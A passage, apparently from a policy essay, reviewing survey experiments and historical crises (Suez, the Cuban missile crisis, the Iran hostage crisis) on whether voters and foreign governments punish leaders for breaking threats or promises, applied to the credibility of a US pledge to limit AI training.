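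Timing is another problem. In a survey, the threat and the retreat are a few sentences apart, so respondents can easily connect them. A real president might break an AI limit two years after announcing it, in a week when the news is about something else. But a survey respondent reads about the retreat only once, while a real voter might hear the opposition repeat it for months. We can't tell from the experiments which of these differences would matter more.

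Experimenters have a partial reply, which is that audience costs can bind a leader as long as he expects voters to punish him. In 2006, Tomz and three Stanford students tested whether politicians expect this by interviewing members of the British House of Commons. They invited all 646 members, and 75 agreed. In an experiment with 47 of them, 27 read that a prime minister had threatened to push out an invader and then done nothing, and 20 read that he had stayed out from the start. In the first group, 59 percent thought most British voters would disapprove, compared with 15 percent in the second. The observed gap was 44 points, but the sample is tiny, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 66. Even the low end suggests that politicians expect voters to disapprove more of an empty threat than of staying out.

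The MPs may expect too much disapproval. Among Tomz's American respondents, 49 percent disapproved of the empty threat, just short of the majority that most of these MPs predicted for British voters. The countries differ, so this is only suggestive. Still, a leader who overestimates the punishment will be more careful about breaking his word than voters would require. The MPs' answers don't show how many of them thought the disapproval would lose a prime minister votes, or would outweigh a good reason to back down.

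The foreign government has to expect the punishment too. In *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) tested this by reversing Tomz's design, so that Americans were the target of the threat. In October 2025 they asked 1,404 people recruited online to imagine a dispute in 2035 over a US military base. In one version, a foreign leader threatens to remove the base by force if the Americans don't leave, then does nothing when they refuse. In the other, he makes no threat. Respondents' estimates of the leader's approval among his own people were 28.6 percentage points lower after the empty threat.

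Before they learned how the story ended, respondents were also more likely to expect an attack if the leader had threatened one, by a little over 20 points. Takei and colleagues take the two results together as evidence that leaders can tie their hands. The first result is stronger evidence than the second, because people might take a threat seriously for reasons unrelated to the leader's voters. The experiment also didn't separate punishment for inconsistency from punishment for belligerence or incompetence. The researchers accept this, which is reasonable because they wanted to know whether an adversary expects any penalty at all.

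Officials may not think like survey respondents. Takei and colleagues defend their use of ordinary Americans partly by citing earlier research on how people judge a country's resolve, in which results from the American public largely held among members of the Israeli parliament. They concede that case studies of real crises have found little sign of foreign leaders reasoning about audience costs, and suggest that selection effects may explain this. Unlike the people in this survey, Chinese officials weighing an American promise could read American opinion polls on the AI limit itself and see how many voters wanted the president to keep it.

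## Do voters punish leaders who promise to hold back and then act?

Tomz and later researchers tested how voters react to presidents who threaten force and then do nothing. A president who broke an AI limit would have promised not to act and then acted. In 2014 Levy and colleagues ran an experiment on the military version, which they call backing in. They reasoned that if voters punish empty threats because they dislike inconsistency, voters should also punish a leader who promises not to use force and then uses it, as Abraham Lincoln and Woodrow Wilson did.

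In earlier researchers' decision tree, a president either threatens the aggressor or stays out, and only a president who made a threat faces a second choice, whether to carry it out or back out. Levy and colleagues added a second choice to the other branch, where a president who has promised to stay out can keep his promise or send troops after all. Researchers can then compare two presidents who took the same final action, one of whom kept his word while the other broke it.

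### Six versions of one crisis

The researchers recruited 2,226 Americans between June and August 2014 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. They reused Tomz's story of a country invading its neighbour, and about 370 people read each of six versions. The president either "said the United States would stay out of the conflict" or announced he would send forces if the attack continued. The attack continued, and he then either sent forces or didn't.

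Levy and colleagues avoided loaded phrases such as "backed down" and "stood firm". They also ended the story at the president's decision, so respondents never learned whether an intervention succeeded or how many soldiers died. In two versions, the president broke his word after receiving new information about whether involvement was in the national interest, and military experts agreed with his decision.

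The table shows the percentage of respondents who approved of how the president handled the situation, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| What the president said | What he did | New information? | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would stay out | Stayed out | – | 51 (46–57) |
| Would stay out | Used force | No | 41 (36–46) |
| Would stay out | Used force | Yes | 51 (46–56) |
| Would use force | Used force | – | 53 (47–58) |
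| Would use force | Stayed out | No | 29 (24–33) |
| Would use force | Stayed out | Yes | 65 (61–70) |

Among presidents who stayed out, the one who had made a threat got 22 points less approval than the one who had promised to stay out. This penalty for backing out is larger than Tomz's 16 points, although the margin of error includes his figure. Among presidents who used force, the one who had promised not to got 12 points less approval than the one who had said he would. This penalty for backing in could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 19 points, but it was smaller than the penalty for backing out, and the difference was statistically significant.

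With new information, the penalty for backing in almost disappeared. Approval rose to 51 percent, only 2 points below that of the president who had threatened force and used it, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance. The president who backed out with new information got 65 percent, 14 points more than the president who had promised to stay out and did. The excuse therefore raised approval by 36 points for a president who backed out and by only 10 for one who backed in, but the penalty for backing in had been only 12 points to begin with.

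Once a president has made a promise or a threat, he can only choose whether to follow through. If he promised to stay out, 51 percent approve when he keeps the promise and 41 percent when he breaks it, or 51 percent either way if he has a good excuse. If he threatened force, 53 percent approve when he uses it and 29 percent when he backs out without an excuse. On these figures, going back on his word without a good excuse lowers his approval by 24 points after a threat, but by only 10 after a promise of restraint.

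Those gaps reflect respondents' views of both the policy and the broken promise. In this crisis the policy mattered little, because presidents who kept their word were about equally popular whether they fought or stayed out. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about cases where the public badly wants the action its president has promised not to take.

### Why was the penalty smaller?

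Levy and colleagues had no theory that predicted which broken commitment voters would punish more, and they offer two tentative explanations for the result.

The first explanation is that respondents may have excused the president by assuming he had learned something new. People who read that he backed in, with no mention of new information, were 8 percentage points more likely to think he had received some than people who read that he backed out. This probably explains only a small part of the 10-point gap between the two penalties. Telling respondents about new information raised approval of backing in by 10 points, so if an extra 8 in every 100 respondents had merely assumed it, approval would have risen by perhaps a point or two. As the researchers admit, the explanation also doesn't show why people would assume new information in one case more than in the other.

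Levy and colleagues' second explanation concerns the wording. The president who made a threat said what would trigger it, so when the attack continued and he sent no forces, he had clearly broken his word. The president who promised to stay out gave no conditions or end date, and the researchers think many respondents took him to mean that the country would stay out for now. If so, those respondents saw a president who went in later as changing his policy, which is less blatant than breaking a promise. The researchers did not test this, but they suggest comparing a plain promise not to intervene with one that adds "at this time" and one that rules out intervention under any circumstances.

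If the second explanation is right, a precise AI limit might be more binding than the promise in the experiment. A president who states the limit as an amount of computation and makes it conditional on China's restraint gives voters a number and a condition to check, and he might lose more than 12 points by breaking that promise. If he says only that the country will hold back on dangerous AI, voters could easily take the promise as temporary, since judgments about which models are dangerous are likely to change as the technology does.

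The researchers also asked respondents about the president's competence, the country's reputation, and its credibility, meaning whether other countries would believe American threats and promises in future. Backing out raised the share of respondents who called the president incompetent by more than 30 percentage points, and it had a similar effect on the shares who thought he had hurt the country's reputation and its credibility. Backing in raised the share who called him incompetent by only 8 points and made little difference to reputation, but it hurt credibility as much as backing out did.

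Levy and colleagues emphasise the credibility result because it is the one harm that respondents saw in both kinds of broken commitment. But if voters cared mostly about credibility, the two presidents should have lost similar amounts of approval. The president who backed in lost about half as much as the one who backed out, and respondents thought him much less incompetent, which fits Nomikos and Sambanis's view that competence matters more. Levy and colleagues call these answers a first cut, partly because people may take "reputation" to mean a reputation for toughness, which a president hardly damages by going to war.

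### How far can one survey be trusted?

The respondents were unusually young, with about 86 percent under 44, compared with 44 percent of all American adults. They were also more likely to be men and to have degrees. Levy and colleagues got similar results when they analysed groups such as men and women separately, although some differences were no longer statistically significant in these smaller groups. This is somewhat reassuring, but older Americans vote at higher rates, and a sample with so few of them is weak evidence of how they would react.

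The 12 points, like Tomz's 16, come from a comparison with a president who kept his word, not with one who had made no commitment. In this experiment, he had threatened force and then used it. Any approval he gained for keeping his word inflates the estimated penalty for backing in, while any approval he lost for making the threat (a belligerence cost) reduces it. The experiment cannot show which effect was bigger.

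The excuse in the story had two parts, new intelligence and the agreement of military experts. In a follow-up survey, Levy and colleagues tested them separately and found that each reduced the penalty, the intelligence slightly more. A secret report that China was about to exceed an AI limit might therefore be enough to reduce the penalty for a president who exceeded it first, even if no scientists endorsed the decision.

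A later attempt to repeat the study raises more serious doubts. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), a preprint by Takei and Paolino, reports the results of running the experiment again in July and August 2021. Respondents again punished the president who backed out, but they were no less supportive of one who backed in than of one who behaved consistently. Takei and Paolino suggest that researchers have overstated the importance of inconsistency, or that voters punish it only at certain times or in certain circumstances.

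If inconsistency matters less than researchers supposed, voters must punish leaders for backing out largely for other reasons, such as belligerence or apparent incompetence. A leader who breaks a promise to limit AI need not show either.

Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, calls the evidence on broken commitments to peace mixed, because a 2017 experiment by Kai Quek, with a design similar to that of Levy and colleagues, also found that citizens punish leaders who break them. Still, Chinese officials could not safely count on a penalty that disappears when the same experiment is repeated. For them, 12 points would be a fairly optimistic guess at how strongly American voters would punish a broken AI limit, and it assumes a president with no excuse.

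### Do foreign observers stop believing a country that breaks its word?

A broken promise could have consequences abroad as well as with voters at home, because other governments may stop believing the country. Some researchers have tested this with promises of restraint, which they call assurances. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, start from Schelling's point about threats. A gunman who says "one more step and I shoot" is also promising not to shoot if his victim stops. If the victim expects him to shoot anyway, he has no reason to stop. A government that makes a demand therefore has to convince its opponent both that it will act if the opponent refuses and that it will hold back if the opponent gives in.

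Cebul and colleagues argue that a stronger country's threats are easier to believe because it is more likely to win a war, but its assurances are harder to believe because it is also better placed to make another demand later. They think a strong country can make up for this by building a reputation for restraint, which means keeping to its past agreements and not pressing for more.

To test the argument, they surveyed 1,028 Americans in March 2018. Respondents imagined advising the US president in 2025, when China was demanding that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. The Chinese leader in the story said that he looked forward to peaceful relations once the dispute was settled. The researchers varied whether China or the United States was militarily stronger in the region, and whether China had kept to an earlier deal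 with Vietnam to divide another group of islands or had pressed Vietnam to renegotiate it.

Respondents then rated, on a five-point scale, how likely China was to challenge American forces in the region even if the United States gave in. Their confidence that China would hold back was about a third of a point higher if China had kept its deal with Vietnam, and about a fifth of a point lower if China was the stronger country. Keeping the deal made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist the demand, and it did not make China's threat any less believable.

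These effects are modest, but they came from a few sentences about a single deal with a different country. In the online appendix, Cebul and colleagues separately analyzed the 296 respondents who were over 40 and had at least a college degree, as a rough substitute for officials. Among them, the effect of a good record was about a quarter larger. These respondents still differ greatly from Chinese or American security officials, who would know much more about the other country's record than a survey can describe.

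An AI limit differs from this scenario because both governments would hold back, and neither would be giving in to a demand. But the argument about power probably still applies. The government with the stronger laboratories could gain more by breaking the limit, so it would have more trouble persuading the other that it would comply. A record of keeping smaller AI agreements would help the United States do this, but it does not yet have much of one.

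One weakness of the study is that China, in pressing Vietnam to renegotiate, both went back on a deal and behaved aggressively towards a neighbour, so respondents who trusted it less may have been reacting to either. Takei tried to separate the two in a preregistered experiment, recording his hypotheses and main measures before collecting the data. In May 2024 he surveyed 1,515 American adults about a future in which either China or Japan announces a massive military build-up. Everyone read about a build-up, but only half also read that it could count as a breach of the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint.

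Respondents who learned of China's commitment were 18 percentage points less likely to say they would believe its commitments in future. For Japan the drop was 5 percentage points, which could have been chance, though a finer four-point scale showed a small but clear loss. Takei had predicted that China, a rival, would lose more credibility than Japan, an ally. People tend to blame a rival's bad behaviour on its character and an ally's on its circumstances, and Americans may also have thought that a stronger Japan would make them safer.

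If Chinese observers judge the United States in the same way, a broken American promise on AI would reduce China's trust the most, even though the promise was meant to win that trust. American allies might forgive the breach, particularly if they expected to share the benefits.

Takei's results were less clear when he asked whether respondents supported the change of policy, wanted to work with the country's government, and trusted its government and its people. Only three of the eight comparisons across the two countries showed a significant loss, and no measure showed a larger loss for China than for Japan. Learning of the breach made no clear difference to whether respondents wanted to work with either government. Similarly, a government that had stopped believing American promises might keep negotiating but demand inspections where it would once have accepted the president's word.

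### Why losing trust abroad is not the same as losing votes

An audience cost can show up in a president's approval ratings within weeks. Much of the damage from lost credibility abroad comes later, in negotiations that a successor may have to conduct. Some of that damage may attach to the president personally. Cebul and colleagues cite research by Jonathan Renshon, Dafoe and Paul Huth which found that reputations are more likely to belong to leaders who have unusual influence over a policy, but can also outlast an administration. A president near the end of his time in office has less reason to worry about damage that his successor will inherit.

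The two audiences also have different interests. If a president breaks an AI limit and puts the United States ahead, American voters may share in the gain, while China falls behind. An excuse that satisfies the voters might not reassure Chinese officials. They might even believe the president had learned something new about what a larger model could do, and be more alarmed as a result.

Foreign governments can punish a broken promise that voters never hear about. Their intelligence services may notice unusual chip purchases or electricity use long before a newspaper does. The governments could then quietly let their own laboratories exceed the limit, or publish the evidence and let American voters react, although voters might not believe an accusation from the Chinese government.

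Cebul and colleagues describe two ways a reputation for restraint can make a promise believable. It can be evidence that a government has limited aims. It can also work like collateral on a loan, because a government that cheats will find it harder to make agreements later. Evidence of limited aims might persuade a rival that the current president does not want to cheat, but it does not solve the commitment problem. The researchers point out that, to solve it, the government must value its reputation more than what it would gain by cheating. If cheating would bring a decisive advantage, the reputation would be worth little by comparison.

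Voters seem to understand that a broken promise hurts their country's credibility abroad, and to forgive the president anyway. In the experiment by Levy and colleagues, new information raised approval of the president who promised to hold back and then acted almost to the level of the president who kept his word. It did much less to change respondents' view that other countries would find American promises harder to believe.

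## Does breaking an agreement cost anything when voters like the new policy?

Levy and colleagues' respondents had no strong preference between fighting and staying out, but voters often care a lot about which policy a government chooses. A worker who will lose her job if tariffs fall is unlikely to punish a president for keeping them high, even if he signed an agreement to lower them.

### A broken trade agreement

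In *Promises or Policies?* (2014), the political scientist Stephen Chaudoin tried to measure how much voters mind a broken agreement once their views on the policy are taken into account. In May and June 2012, his respondents read about a politician deciding whether to put up trade barriers. They saw arguments for and against the barriers, learned what the politician had decided, and said whether they approved. Chaudoin randomly varied the argument against, so that some respondents read that the barriers would break earlier international agreements and others read a different objection. Afterwards he asked everyone about their general views on trade policy.

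Across the whole sample, approval fell significantly when respondents learned of the broken agreement, much as Tomz had found for empty threats. But the drop was concentrated among respondents with no opinion on trade, while supporters and opponents of free trade hardly reacted.

Opponents of free trade didn't mind the broken agreement because they had got the barriers they wanted. The weak reaction among supporters of free trade is more surprising. They probably disapproved of the barriers already, so the broken agreement did little to lower their approval further.

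Chaudoin asked for people's views on trade after they had read the story, so people shocked by the broken agreement might have claimed to favour free trade. In a follow-up survey, he primed respondents to favour one side instead of asking for their views, and the results were similar.

If AI works the same way, a president who breaks a training limit will lose approval for the broken promise mainly among people who are undecided about limits. Take an invented example in which 40 of 100 voters want larger models, 35 want the limit and 25 are undecided. When the president exceeds the limit, 8 of the first group start to approve of him and 6 of the second group stop. If he had promised nothing, he would be up 2 points. Because he did promise, 5 of the undecided voters also turn against him, and he ends up down 3 points. The result depends on the size of the undecided group. If a long public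 argument about AI had shrunk it from 25 voters to 5, he might lose only 1 of them by breaking the promise and still gain 1 point overall.

That is discouraging for promises on any subject people feel strongly about. The working-paper version of *Promises or Policies?* (Chaudoin 2012) gives an example from Kenya, which joined the International Criminal Court in 2005. After the violence that followed the 2007 election, the court began proceedings against six Kenyan politicians. In a January 2012 poll, 82 percent of respondents in the Nyanza region said they were happy the court was pursuing the six, compared with 44 percent in the Central region. Support was lower where the accused politicians were popular. Kenya's commitment applied equally to both regions, so it can't explain the difference. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard reached a similar view of voters' priorities by studying historical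 crises.

Chaudoin also compared several reasons for opposing a policy that broke a treaty. Respondents cared more about foreign retaliation and about breaking the law than about inconsistency. Chaudoin describes a 2008 experiment by Tomz in which people who read that an embargo on Burmese imports would violate international law were 17 percent more likely to oppose it. A president who broke an AI limit set by treaty might therefore lose more support than one who broke a promise made only in a speech. Fear of retaliation would also add to voters' opposition, but less if they expected breaking the limit to bring a decisive advantage.

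### Climate pledges as a yardstick

A supporter of free trade can see that a trade barrier is bad policy without reading any agreement. Few people could judge a national emissions policy that easily, and fewer still could judge an AI training run. In such cases, voters might learn something from a public target that they couldn't work out for themselves.

Casler, Clark and Zucker (2024), in *Do Pledges Bind?*, make this argument about the 2015 Paris Agreement, under which each country sets its own target for cutting greenhouse gases and faces no formal penalty for missing it. The pledges resemble an AI limit in that governments make them publicly and in peacetime, keeping them is expensive, and a country that breaks its pledge may gain on competitors who keep theirs. Casler and colleagues think a target reduces a complicated subject to the simple question of whether the country is on track,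 so voters can punish a government that falls behind.

They looked for signs of this in about 95,000 fifteen-second clips of television news about climate change. Clips that mentioned Paris were about 10 percentage points more likely to contain words such as "meet", "fail", "target" or "track". The list also included "pledge" and "commit", which are hard to avoid when discussing an agreement made up of pledges. However, the result held with thousands of other word lists.

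In the main experiment, in late 2022, 2,013 American adults imagined the presidential election of 2028. In this scenario, the United States had pledged in 2025 to cut emissions by 65 percent from 2005 levels by 2035. Each respondent saw ten pairs of invented candidates and chose one from each pair. The candidates varied at random in twelve ways, including party, age and position on taxes. Some promised to meet the pledge and avert the worst effects of climate change, and others said they would not meet it, so that fossil fuels would stay cheap.

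Rejecting the pledge lowered a candidate's expected vote share by 6 percentage points. Of the policy positions in the survey, only tax cuts for high earners alone lowered it more. Among Democrats the drop was 13 points, while Republicans slightly preferred candidates who rejected the pledge. But in contests between the two parties, Democrats chose their own party's candidate 67 percent of the time, and still did so 60 percent of the time when that candidate had rejected the pledge.

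The 6 points do not cleanly measure an audience cost. A voter who cared about the climate but not about promises would also have preferred the candidate who offered to cut emissions. The candidates also had not made the pledge themselves, so choosing one who rejected it was different from forgiving a president who broke his own promise.

Casler and colleagues tried to deal with the first problem in another experiment. One group read that a president's policies were generally pro-climate. The other also read that the policies were likely to help the country meet its climate goals. The second group approved of the president more, which the researchers take as evidence that the pledge matters beyond a general liking for green policy. That may be so, but the extra words also suggest that the policies would work, which people with no interest in promises would welcome. The comparison also measures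 a reward for keeping a pledge, which may not be the same size as the punishment for breaking one.

A third experiment varied whether a sitting president was meeting the American pledge and whether similar countries were meeting theirs. Respondents disapproved of a president who fell short, especially if the other countries were on track. An American president might likewise lose more approval for exceeding an AI limit if China was visibly keeping to it. Republicans disapproved as well, although in the election experiment a candidate's position on the pledge had hardly affected their votes. Perhaps they dislike a missed pledge when they read about little else, but care more about other things when choosing a president.

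A pledge can therefore affect how voters react, beyond their existing policy preferences, in two ways. It can sway people who have no view on the policy, as the trade agreement did in Chaudoin's survey. It can also alert people who want restraint but would not otherwise know that a president had abandoned it. These voters may not care about inconsistency, but their disapproval still counts as an audience cost if the president would have avoided it by promising nothing. Neither mechanism has much effect on voters who want the larger model. Opinion polls can indicate how many Americans fall into each group.

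### Why a party might promise what it won't deliver

In December 2020 Prime Minister Boris Johnson committed the United Kingdom to cutting its greenhouse gas emissions to at least 68 percent below 1990 levels by 2030. In September 2023 Rishi Sunak, a later prime minister from the same party, announced that he would delay the end of sales of new petrol and diesel cars and the phase-out of gas boilers, both of which mattered for meeting the country's climate targets. In *Shaming Paris*, Melnick and Smith (2025) describe a common interpretation that Sunak wanted to spare voters the expense before an election and present Labour as the costlier choice.

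He lost that election in July 2024, but other issues dominated the campaign, so the defeat should not be called an audience cost. The episode is better evidence of what he expected. If the common reading is right, he badly needed votes and thought he would gain more than he would lose by retreating from a green commitment.

Melnick and Smith's formal model explains how a party might benefit from such a commitment even if it never meant to keep it. A Green party and a Brown party compete for office, and the Brown party finds cutting emissions more costly. The party in power sets a national target. After an election, the winner decides how much to do to meet it, and other countries shame the government if they judge it has fallen short. Voters in the model work out what each party would do under the target and vote for the one whose policy they prefer, without punishing inconsistency.

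Suppose, with invented numbers, that the typical voter wants emissions to fall by 30 percent, and the Brown party, while in office, sets a target of 60 percent. If elected, the Green party would meet the target to avoid being shamed for missing it, while the Brown party would accept the shame and cut emissions by only 20 percent. The voter prefers a 20 percent cut to a 60 percent cut, so she votes Brown. The target helps the Brown party, which intends to miss it, because it makes the Green party's policy more expensive than the voter wants.

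A party that disliked AI limits could use the same trick by announcing a very strict limit and leaving voters to conclude that only its opponents would enforce it. Chinese officials should then be wary of treating a strict promise as a sincere one. The model also has a more hopeful case, in which climate policy has little effect on how people vote and a Green government can set a high target to push a later Brown government into doing more than it wants to. A president near the end of his term might similarly use a public AI limit to constrain his successor, but in this model the constraint would come from foreign shaming, not from voters.

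### Talking a way out of a breach

Governments that break agreements usually try to explain themselves. Morse and Pratt (2022), in *Strategies of Contestation*, tested how Americans respond when their own government does this. In May 2020 they asked 2,529 people in the United States to imagine that a future government had broken a treaty on torture, trade or chemical weapons, and that the treaty's expert body had said so publicly. Some respondents were given no response from the government. Others read that it had apologised or promised to do better, fired a low-level official, or attacked the treaty system.

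Each of these three approaches won the government more support than staying silent, but less than a later expert finding that it had not broken the treaty. When the government attacked the system, it said either that the experts had no authority to judge the United States or that its first duty was to protect American interests, even against international law. The appeal to American interests did more to make the government seem honest and loyal to its citizens.

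A president who had exceeded an AI limit to stay ahead of China would very likely make that appeal. But attacking the system made respondents more inclined to expect further violations, and Chinese officials who heard the speech would presumably expect them too. Hawkish respondents gave a government less credit for seeming law-abiding, so a president whose supporters were mostly hawks would have less reason to worry about creating that expectation.

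Nobody in that experiment responded to the government's excuse. *Smoke and Mirrors* (Morse and Pratt 2025) added a reply from a United Nations expert body, but asked respondents to judge a foreign government instead of their own. In September 2024, about 2,800 Americans read one story about a suspected invasion and another about mass arrests of opposition members. In each, the accused government declined to comment or offered one of three defences. Morse and Pratt combined respondents' support for four responses, including sanctions and public condemnation, into an index of willingness to punish. The table gives the wording from the invasion story and the combined results for both stories.

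| Defence | What the government said | Change in willingness to punish, compared with no comment | After the UN replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denying the facts | Separatists carried out the attack | −0.16 | No reduction left |
| Rejecting the rule | Old limits on military force are obsolete | Not statistically significant | No significant change |
| Saying the rule does not apply | It was defending itself against countries that harbour terrorists | −0.28 | Smaller reduction, but not gone |

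Denials worked by making respondents less certain that the government was guilty, and the UN removed that doubt by citing physical evidence and eyewitnesses. When the government claimed an exception, respondents remained sure of what it had done but found it less outrageous. The UN's reply to that claim recovered only about 0.1 of the 0.28. Telling respondents that people had criticised the UN for bias did not significantly change these results.

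Morse and Pratt ran the same test on foreign policy officials. They messaged about 22,000 LinkedIn users who worked for foreign and defence ministries, mainly in nine countries, and got 285 usable responses, more than half of them from Americans. The officials reacted much as the public had. Again the UN could cancel the effect of a denial but not that of a claimed exception, though with so few officials the effect of denial on its own fell just short of statistical significance. Officials from richer Western countries seemed more open to claimed exceptions, and those from countries such as India and Nigeria seemed more open to denials, but these differences could be due to chance. Only about 2 percent of the people contacted took part, and the researchers did not target China, so the results are a poor guide to how officials in Beijing would react.

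A president accused of breaking an AI limit could use either of the defences that worked. He could deny that any laboratory had exceeded the limit, which voters would find hard to check unless inspectors had access to the data centres. With evidence from inside, inspectors might refute him as effectively as the UN refuted denials in the experiment. He could also admit the training run and say that the limit no longer applied because China had exceeded it first. In the invasion story, the UN argued that fear of terrorism did not justify an attack, but it did not dispute that the terrorists existed. Inspectors who could show that China had kept to the limit would be disputing a fact, so they might rebut the president's excuse more effectively than the UN did. They could do much less against a president who admitted that China had complied and said that American interests came first.

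## What do historians find in real crises?

Two studies of real crises found hardly any sign of audience costs. Snyder and Borghard's *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) examined threats that democracies made against authoritarian states after 1945. *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012), by Marc Trachtenberg, a historian by training, covered about a dozen great-power crises. In a real crisis, voters have to notice an empty threat and decide whether they care, while a foreign government tries to guess what they will decide. If this process holds leaders to their word, opinion polls, parliamentary debates and records of private meetings should contain some trace of it.

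### Looking for the easiest cases

Snyder and Borghard searched a standard database of international crises and chose the ones that seemed most likely to support the theory. They looked for crises in which a leader had issued a clear ultimatum, preferably with a show of force, or in which domestic politics seemed to favor the theory, for instance because officials privately worried that the leader would be punished for backing down. If the theory failed in these crises, it would be unlikely to do better in less clear-cut ones.

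The most convincing evidence would be a public that opposed military action, heard its leader threaten to use force anyway, and then punished him for not doing so. Those voters would have got the policy they wanted, so only his failure to keep his word could explain their anger. Snyder and Borghard found no clear case of this. A hawkish public's anger is much harder to interpret, because the leader's inaction might have angered voters just as much if he had never made a threat.

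Historians find that leaders avoid threats that would bind them, because they want to stay flexible. They also find that voters care more about the policy than about whether a leader's actions match his words, and that voters care about national honour whether or not the leader has threatened anything. In the cases they study, authoritarian governments that receive threats do not seem to reason about audience costs in the way the theory requires.

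### Suez, 1956

In July 1956 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal, which a British- and French-owned company had been running. Britain and France secretly invited Israel to invade Egypt and give them a pretext to seize the canal. Israel attacked on October 29. The next day Britain and France gave both sides 12 hours to withdraw ten miles from the canal, and told Egypt to let their troops occupy positions along it. They threatened to intervene with whatever force they needed if either side refused.

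Nasser refused. British and French aircraft bombed Egyptian airfields, and a small force landed at the northern end of the canal. The United States then threatened to cut off Britain's access to dollars when the pound was already in trouble, and on November 6 Britain and France stopped fighting. Their troops withdrew without gaining control of the canal. Few democratic leaders have issued such a clear ultimatum and then fallen so far short of enforcing it.

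British pollsters asked about the crisis throughout the autumn. The table gives percentages from the polls that Snyder and Borghard collected.

| When | Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Should Britain threaten to send troops unless Egypt agrees to its proposals? | 34 | 49 |
| November 1–2 | Is Britain right to take military action? | 37 | 44 |
| December | Was Britain right to take military action? | 49 | 36 |
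| December | Was Britain right to accept the ceasefire? | 53 | 34 |

On November 10 and 11, a few days after the retreat, 53 percent agreed with how Prime Minister Anthony Eden had handled the situation. This public was close to the one in the ideal test because more people opposed the ultimatum than supported it. Eden's standing did not suffer when he abandoned it. In France, satisfaction with Prime Minister Guy Mollet rose from 29 percent in July to 39 percent the following March.

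Eden's critics rarely complained about the gap between his threat and his actions. The opposition Labour Party had attacked the use of force from the start. The fifteen members of his own Conservative Party who abstained in a confidence vote in December had wanted a harder line all along. Others accused him of poor judgment and of lying to Parliament about the arrangement with Israel. A president who let a laboratory secretly exceed an AI limit would probably have to lie about it too, so the complaint about lying may be more relevant to AI than anything Eden's critics said about the ultimatum.

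Eden resigned in January 1957 because of his health, although a few hawkish Conservatives may have encouraged him to go. His party increased its majority at the next election, in 1959.

One objection to the Suez case is that Eden partly carried out his threat. Snyder and Borghard reply that nobody in Britain claimed the half-hearted operation had fulfilled it, and that in Tomz's experiment a limited use of force increased the penalty for backing down. But British voters could also see that Washington had made Eden stop, which gave him a better excuse than if he had lost his nerve. Suez is therefore good evidence that voters do not automatically punish a leader for abandoning a threat, but weaker evidence about how they treat one who simply changes his mind.

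Nasser did pay attention to British politics. His adviser Mohammed Heikal recalled that Nasser had planned to go into hiding and fight a guerrilla war, but dropped the plan after seeing film of a huge anti-war rally in London. Eden's dependence on voters made his threat less believable because so many of them visibly opposed it. By the same reasoning, an American promise to limit AI training could be more believable if large crowds were demanding the limit.

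### Cuba, 1962

On September 4, 1962, President John F. Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union placed offensive missiles in Cuba. A Republican senator had been publicising rumours of missile deployments. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later said that the administration had issued the warning for domestic political reasons and had not seriously expected the Soviets to do anything so crazy. By mid-October, Kennedy knew that the Soviets had placed such missiles in Cuba.

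Recordings of President Kennedy's meetings about the missiles in Cuba contain some of the best evidence for audience costs in any of these crises. On October 16, 1962, he told his advisers, half joking, that a month earlier he should have said "that we don't care". He had said that the United States would not accept the missiles, and he thought it would run greater risks if it now did nothing. Since he wished he had kept quiet, his statement had presumably made it a little harder for him to back down.

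Snyder and Borghard question whether Kennedy was thinking about voters. When Bundy spoke of "two different audiences" later in the crisis, he meant the Soviets and America's NATO allies. Kennedy and his advisers did also worry about voters. The Treasury secretary, Douglas Dillon, warned in a note that the Republicans might win the House of Representatives if the missiles became operational. Robert Kennedy told his brother that he would have been impeached if he had not acted, and the president agreed. But 70 percent of Americans had wanted tougher measures against Cuba before the public learned of the missiles, so Kennedy would have been in trouble for tolerating them even if he had never mentioned them.

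The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, pointed out that in its September warning the administration had said it would act, but not that it would invade. He thought surveillance, a naval blockade and a further warning might be enough to satisfy the public. On October 22 Kennedy announced a blockade and demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles. He and his brother also feared looking too belligerent. When the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to trade the missiles in Cuba for American ones in Turkey, Robert Kennedy worried that an ordinary person would think the offer reasonable and wonder why the United States would bomb Cuba instead.

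In return for Khrushchev removing his missiles from Cuba, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade the island and secretly promised to take American missiles out of Turkey. The promise not to invade was a restraint promise. Publicity about it worried him less because allies would not think worse of America for giving up a risky invasion, but they might have thought it an unreliable protector if they had known about Turkey. A president might find an AI limit similarly easy to announce, unless allies saw American AI as part of their protection.

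Khrushchev does not seem to have thought about American audience costs, so they could hardly have influenced him. His foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told him that putting missiles in Cuba would cause a "political explosion" in the United States, but Khrushchev went ahead. He expected Kennedy to keep any discovery quiet until after the November elections, by which time the missiles would be ready to fire. One of his assistants recalled that nobody had realised that proposing the Turkish trade in public would make things harder for the White House.

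### When the public was already angry

Voters appear to have punished President Jimmy Carter during the Iran hostage crisis, when his approval ratings collapsed. In November 1979 Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran. On April 17, 1980, Carter said that some kind of military action would be the only step left if new sanctions failed. A rescue mission failed a week later, and he never took the military action he had threatened.

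However, the public had lost patience before Carter made that threat. In January, 58 percent thought he should have done more to end the crisis. On April 8, 71 percent agreed that Iran's leader had made the United States look "weak and helpless". In December, after Carter had failed to follow through and had lost the presidential election, 70 percent agreed. If the unfulfilled threat itself had embarrassed voters, that figure should probably have risen. Snyder and Borghard found no direct complaints about the gap between his threats to Iran and his actions, though they acknowledge that no pollster asked about it.

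The 1962 border war between India and China seems to fit Fearon's theory better. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, had negotiated privately with China over a remote stretch of mountains. In September 1959 he published the correspondence, which enraged the Indian public. He reportedly told a colleague that if he gave up the disputed territory, "I shall no longer be Prime Minister of India". He then refused to compromise and moved troops forward, and in October 1962 China attacked and defeated them.

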